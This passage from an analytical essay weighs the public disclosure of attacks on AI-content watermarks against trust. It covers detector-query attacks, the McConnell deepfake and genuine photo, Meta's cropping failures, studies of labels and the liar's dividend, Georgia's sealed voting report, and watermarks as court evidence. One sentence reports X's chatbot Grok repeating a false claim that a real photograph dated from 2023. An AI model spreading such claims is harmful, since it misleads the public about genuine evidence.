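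Restricting access to the detector does more against attackers. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) studied a defence for image watermarks that is provably secure against people who can't consult the detector. They showed that someone who can submit a large batch of queries can recover the defence's secret and use it against every later picture. This is an amortisation attack, a kind the final Code had stopped listing four months earlier. Limits on queries per account help only a little, because an attacker can spread a batch over many accounts and a longer time.

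Lee and Chang name the AI Act as one reason public detectors are becoming normal, so the law that requires watermarks is also helping to make this attack possible. They designed a replacement that uses a fresh secret for each picture, and proved that an attacker with batch access does essentially no better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong. They tested it on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but a company would still have to make it work in its own products.

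Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that if detectors are closed, a company can satisfy the law with a mark that most people who see the content cannot check. This criticism is largely out of date for images, since Google and OpenAI both run public checkers, but it is accurate for text. The drafters argued for the restriction on the grounds that weak detectors mislead the public, and OpenAI's figures support them. Someone who checks a lightly edited passage and gets a negative result may well conclude that a person wrote it.

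### Whether attacks are ignored once a tool is mandatory

The companies still treat their watermarks as vulnerable. They limit access to their text detectors and warn users that people can remove the marks, and OpenAI measured how badly editing damages its own watermark. Even so, parts of this record suggest that published attacks stop mattering once the law requires a tool. OpenAI launched a watermark that fails after moderate editing, more companies adopted SynthID after April, and the Code's robustness rules became looser.

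Attacks on image watermarks support the case for two layers, which the drafters had accepted from the beginning, but attacks on text watermarks helped persuade the drafters to ask for less. The AI Act requires only what is technically feasible, so if a researcher shows that no text watermark survives rewording, every company can argue that a weak one is good enough. Evidence that a rival's watermark survives the same attack at a similar cost weakens that argument. Papers that compare attacks on several schemes are therefore more useful to regulators than papers that attack only one.

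Individual disclosures have had little visible effect on the European rules so far, but most of the strongest evidence is too recent to have influenced them. MarkNull appeared two months after the final text, and Lee and Chang's paper appeared in October. Such work could still affect the rules through the official tests meant to replace companies' internal ones. If those tests include regeneration attacks and count the pictures that lose their mark, companies will have to report results that the Code currently lets them leave out.

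## What disclosure does to public trust

A company legally required to keep a weak watermark can still tell people how weak it is. Trust in a tool, such as the checker that looks for OpenAI's watermark, is different from trust in the content people check with it, such as a news photograph, and from trust in the body that runs or requires the tool, such as an election office or a regulator. People who worry that disclosure will also make the public stop believing genuine evidence are mixing up these three kinds of trust.

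A published attack on a safety tool shouldn't equally affect trust in the tool, the content it checks and the regulator that relies on it. Somebody who learns that a watermark is easy to remove should read less into a failure to detect one, but has no new reason to doubt a photograph of an event that several reporters witnessed. Even a reliable tool can't guarantee that content is true, since valid credentials don't verify that the event shown took place, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out. A regulator that has always said watermarks can fail should lose little trust when one does.

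### Two mistaken conclusions

People can misread news of an attack. They may keep treating a missing mark as proof that a picture is real, or decide that because one tool broke, nothing can be checked.

When a detector finds no watermark in a picture, that is only weak evidence that the picture is real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 pictures circulate during a news event and 300 of them are AI-made. Generators that add a watermark produced 180 of the 300, and the detector finds the mark in 80% of those, or 144. It finds nothing in the other 156 AI-made pictures or in the 700 real ones. A picture without a detected mark then has an 18% chance of being AI-made, compared with 30% before the check.

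Now suppose a researcher publishes a removal attack, and enough people use it that the detector catches only 40% of the watermarked fakes. The chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made rises to 25%. But the detector still flags 72 pictures, all of them fake, and anyone who stops using it loses those results.

A forgery attack, by contrast, makes the detector's positive results less reliable. If forgers put the mark on 20 of the real pictures and nobody removes any marks, 20 of the detector's 164 positive results (12%) are wrong. A public warning is therefore more useful if it specifies whether to doubt positive or negative results.

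### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, went into hospital on 14 June 2026 and stayed out of public view for weeks. On 7 July an account on X posted a picture that appeared to show him on life support. Payne (2026) reported in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* that OpenAI's public checker found a SynthID watermark in it. The fact-checking site Snopes also identified the picture as AI-made on 8 July, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*. The watermark had survived screenshots shared on Reddit and X, according to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026).

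Anyone who had concluded from the April attack that SynthID was useless would have skipped a check that gave the right answer. Payne also had other evidence. The tubes merged into one another, the machines in the background were warped, and no credible news outlet had reported the claim, so the fact-check would probably have stood even if somebody had stripped the watermark.

On 12 July McConnell's office released a real photograph of him in a rehabilitation centre, holding a newspaper. Social media users said that it looked AI-made or dated from 2023, and X's chatbot Grok repeated the claim about 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, ran the picture through Google's and OpenAI's checkers, and neither found a mark. A fake from another company's generator could have given the same result, so the checks couldn't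 settle the argument. McCullough also consulted two forensics specialists, Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid, who co-developed PhotoDNA. Their teams found no sign of AI generation.

One X user posted a close-up of the newspaper, with garbled text, as if it came from the photograph. *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* (Thompson, 2026) showed that AI had invented the sharp letters. The copy of the photograph in the same post was only 713 by 660 pixels, too coarse to contain them.

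The watermark exposed the fake image but could not show that the real photograph was genuine. A camera's signed metadata is meant to do that, although a determined doubter could have cited the forged Nikon images as a reason to distrust it. Snopes uses SynthID in practically all its stories about fake images but advises against relying on it alone.

### Meta's detector and cropped pictures

In the same week, Meta previewed a public detector for pictures made with Muse Image, its new image generator. Meta said on its website that the detector could recognise them even after cropping. Vyas and Davis (2026) reported in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* that the detector verified all 40 original pictures in a Reuters test, but failed on 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and half of their size. With so few pictures, the true failure rate could plausibly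 be from 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

Reuters had little reason to wait before publishing, since cropping a picture takes no special skill. The test also contradicted a specific promise on Meta's website. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement over catching none. Meta's tool caught 45% of the cropped pictures. A positive result is still useful to a fact-checker, but a negative result on a cropped picture means very little.

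EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union service, surveyed the public detectors that summer. The detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner each covered only that company's own tools, so a negative result from one does not rule out content made with another company's tools. The survey also found that Google's detector had missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It recommends using detectors for a first check and then traditional verification.

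### What people believe when labels can be wrong

Researchers do not seem to have tested how hearing about a published attack affects what people believe. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI labels, which platforms often base on signed metadata.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on every AI-made image. For the last group, a third of the labels were wrong, so some AI-made images had no label and some human-made images had one.

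Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI-made images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with AI-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the picture.

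People in the third group kept relying on the labels despite the errors, and so believed false claims whose AI-made images had no label. The researchers also asked whether people had noticed any AI-made images without a label. In the third group 72% said yes, but so did 67% of the second group, where every AI-made image had one. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Still, many people suspected errors where there were none and relied on the labels anyway, so a vague warning that labels are sometimes wrong may change little.

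When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy. It also describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues labelled the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by people or by AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of both. By analogy, news that some marks are forged could make people wary of genuine ones.

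Other results suggest that the harm to trust would be limited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults and found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues explained to 18 people, across five discussion groups, how labels can go wrong. Some participants were surprised at how easily metadata can be removed, and many said they would lose confidence in the labels if they saw errors. At the end, they still favoured having labels. This is the closest anyone has come to testing disclosure, but the participants were few and unusually comfortable with technology, and they discussed errors in general, not an attack on a tool they used.

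On a cautious reading, disclosure probably won't make most people abandon labels, and it may not stop them from over-relying on labels either. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on how people judge posts when they know a system's error risk as a number. Without that research, operators can't be sure that publishing an error rate will change how the public reads a result.

### The liar's dividend

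The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a dishonest person gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that measured this benefit with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a real story, as text or, in two of the experiments, as video, about something embarrassing that one of four politicians had said. In four experiments the politician then either stayed silent or called the story fake. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

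| Politician's claim | Change in support after a text story | Change in support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | Up 0.17 standard deviations | No clear change |
| Opponents are behind it | Up 0.21 standard deviations | No clear change in 2021; up 0.14 in 2022 |

A single denial had moderate effects. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read a text story with no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read either denial. In the last experiment, 44% believed the politician had really made the remark when there was no reply, and about 35% did after a denial. Earlier experiments, which used less precise questions, found no clear change in belief.

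Denials didn't reduce trust in the news media compared with silence, perhaps because only 23% to 33% of people trusted the media to begin with. Trust was lower after a denial than after an apology, which confirms that the report was right.

Nobody in these experiments mentioned a broken detector. After a forgery attack is published, a dishonest politician could say that somebody had put an AI company's watermark on a genuine picture of him, or point to a positive result that a forger had arranged. Such a specific excuse might work better than the bare claims that mostly failed against video. The video results also predate the spread of realistic AI video, so people may now find the excuse easier to believe.

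Keeping attacks secret wouldn't remove the liar's dividend, because the politicians gained support without citing any technical evidence, and a plain denial did almost as well as a claim of fakery. In another experiment, the same team found that fact-checking can eliminate the gains. Fact-checkers can only do this if they know which results to rely on, so they need to know about an attack at least as much as the liar does.

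### Georgia's sealed report on voting machines

From 2021 to 2023, Georgia faced the question of whether hiding a flaw protects public confidence. The state requires in-person voters to mark their ballots on a touchscreen machine made by Dominion Voting Systems. The machine prints the ballot with a QR code that voters can't read, and a scanner counts the votes from that code. Voters and campaigners sued the state, and in September 2020 the court let their experts test a machine.

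J. Alex Halderman (2023) of the University of Michigan writes that he and Drew Springall of Auburn University found flaws in nearly every part of the voting system they tested. The worst would let somebody with access to a county's central election computer spread malicious software to every machine in the county. The researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes.

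| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2021 | Halderman files the report under seal, and the state's lawyers receive it |
| December 2021 | The court orders the parties to share it with Dominion |
| February 2022 | The court lets the researchers send it to CISA, the federal agency for election security |
| 3 June 2022 | CISA publishes a warning that lists nine flaws but gives few details |
| 16 March 2023 | A federal commission certifies Dominion's updated software |
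| June 2023 | The court releases the report with narrow redactions |

Judge Amy Totenberg sealed the report because someone might use it to hack an election, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In January 2022, an outside expert speculated that she also feared for voters' confidence. Brad Raffensperger, who oversees Georgia's elections, said that Halderman had found the flaws only because he had unusual access, and that normal security would stop a real attack. Dominion hired the non-profit MITRE, which judged the attacks impractical on the assumption that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment.

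Outsiders had already copied Georgia's voting software in Coffee County in January 2021. By June, at least ten people had received it, according to a court declaration by Skoglund (2022). Sealing the report kept its specific findings from them, but they could look for flaws themselves. Dominion, the company that could fix the software, didn't receive the report for five months, and officials elsewhere who used the same machine waited longer.

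Keeping the report secret did little for public confidence either. Votebeat's *Why the debate over a computer scientist's Dominion report is so heated* described how the sealed report had become tangled up with conspiracy theories by January 2022. That month, in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary Raffensperger Calls on J. Alex Halderman* (2022), Raffensperger himself called for its release, complaining that the "secret report" was producing misleading news stories. He also accused Halderman of being paid to support an activist lawsuit. Eventually the plaintiffs, the state, Dominion and CISA all asked the court to unseal the report.

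The release of Halderman's report didn't end the argument over Georgia's voting machines. In the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), Raffensperger cited MITRE's analysis as proof that the state's elections were secure and accused "election deniers" of undermining confidence. VoterGA, a campaign group that had opposed the machines for years, used Halderman's report in *Unseal All Ballots or Unplug System* to demand that the state stop using them. Both seem to have found support for what they already believed. There appears to be no survey of Georgians' confidence before and after the release, so nobody can say how much it changed.

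Sealing the report was reasonable while Dominion worked on an update, but the months of delay before Dominion and CISA saw it are hard to justify. Raffensperger probably gave voters a better reason to distrust his office by postponing the update until after the 2024 presidential election than the flaws did. A regulator that kept quiet about a broken watermark would run a similar risk, because people could later ask what it had known and why it hadn't acted.

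### Watermarks as evidence in court

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan asked whether a text watermark could serve as evidence in court. They tested three designs, including an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text, against the Daubert standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Judges consider whether a method can be tested, has been reviewed by experts, has a known error rate, has standards for its use, and is generally accepted by specialists.

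Tamim and Khan generated 30 watermarked passages of 50 tokens for each of three designs. The detectors recognised only nine passages for one design, five for another and six for the third. Tamim and Khan then had an AI model reword the passages several times each. When the original's watermark had been detected, the detectors missed it in every reworded version for two designs and in 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text. They concluded that all three designs clearly met only two of the five Daubert factors, testability and expert review, because the error rates were too unstable and no forensic standards existed.

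Much of the poor detection is due to the short passages. In a design that favours half the vocabulary, the threshold Tamim and Khan used for two of the three would require at least 40 favoured tokens out of 50, or 80%, compared with about 64% in a 200-token passage. The EU's Code doesn't require watermarks on texts this short, so the test is weak evidence about the texts that companies must mark. The 58 of 59 also came from only six original passages, and Tamim and Khan did not test Google's own detector.

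In the study's opening example, a prosecutor produces a watermarked text and the defence rewords it until the mark disappears. This is less damaging than it looks, because the original still carries the mark, and showing that somebody could have removed it doesn't explain how it got there. Removal matters when a lawyer argues that a text without a mark must be human. A defendant facing a positive result should ask about forgery and false positives instead. The study's more worrying result is that the open-source SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 reworded human texts (5.4%), including a standard typing-test sentence. The other two designs flagged none of 237.

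Tamim and Khan acknowledge that their findings could undermine trust in watermarks too early or help people who oppose the legal mandates. They published anyway because courts had accepted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades before anyone properly tested them, and innocent people went to prison. That is a good reason to publish before the first trial. But a judge who reads only the paper's title could wrongly reject a much better test, such as one on a long text with a measured false-positive rate.
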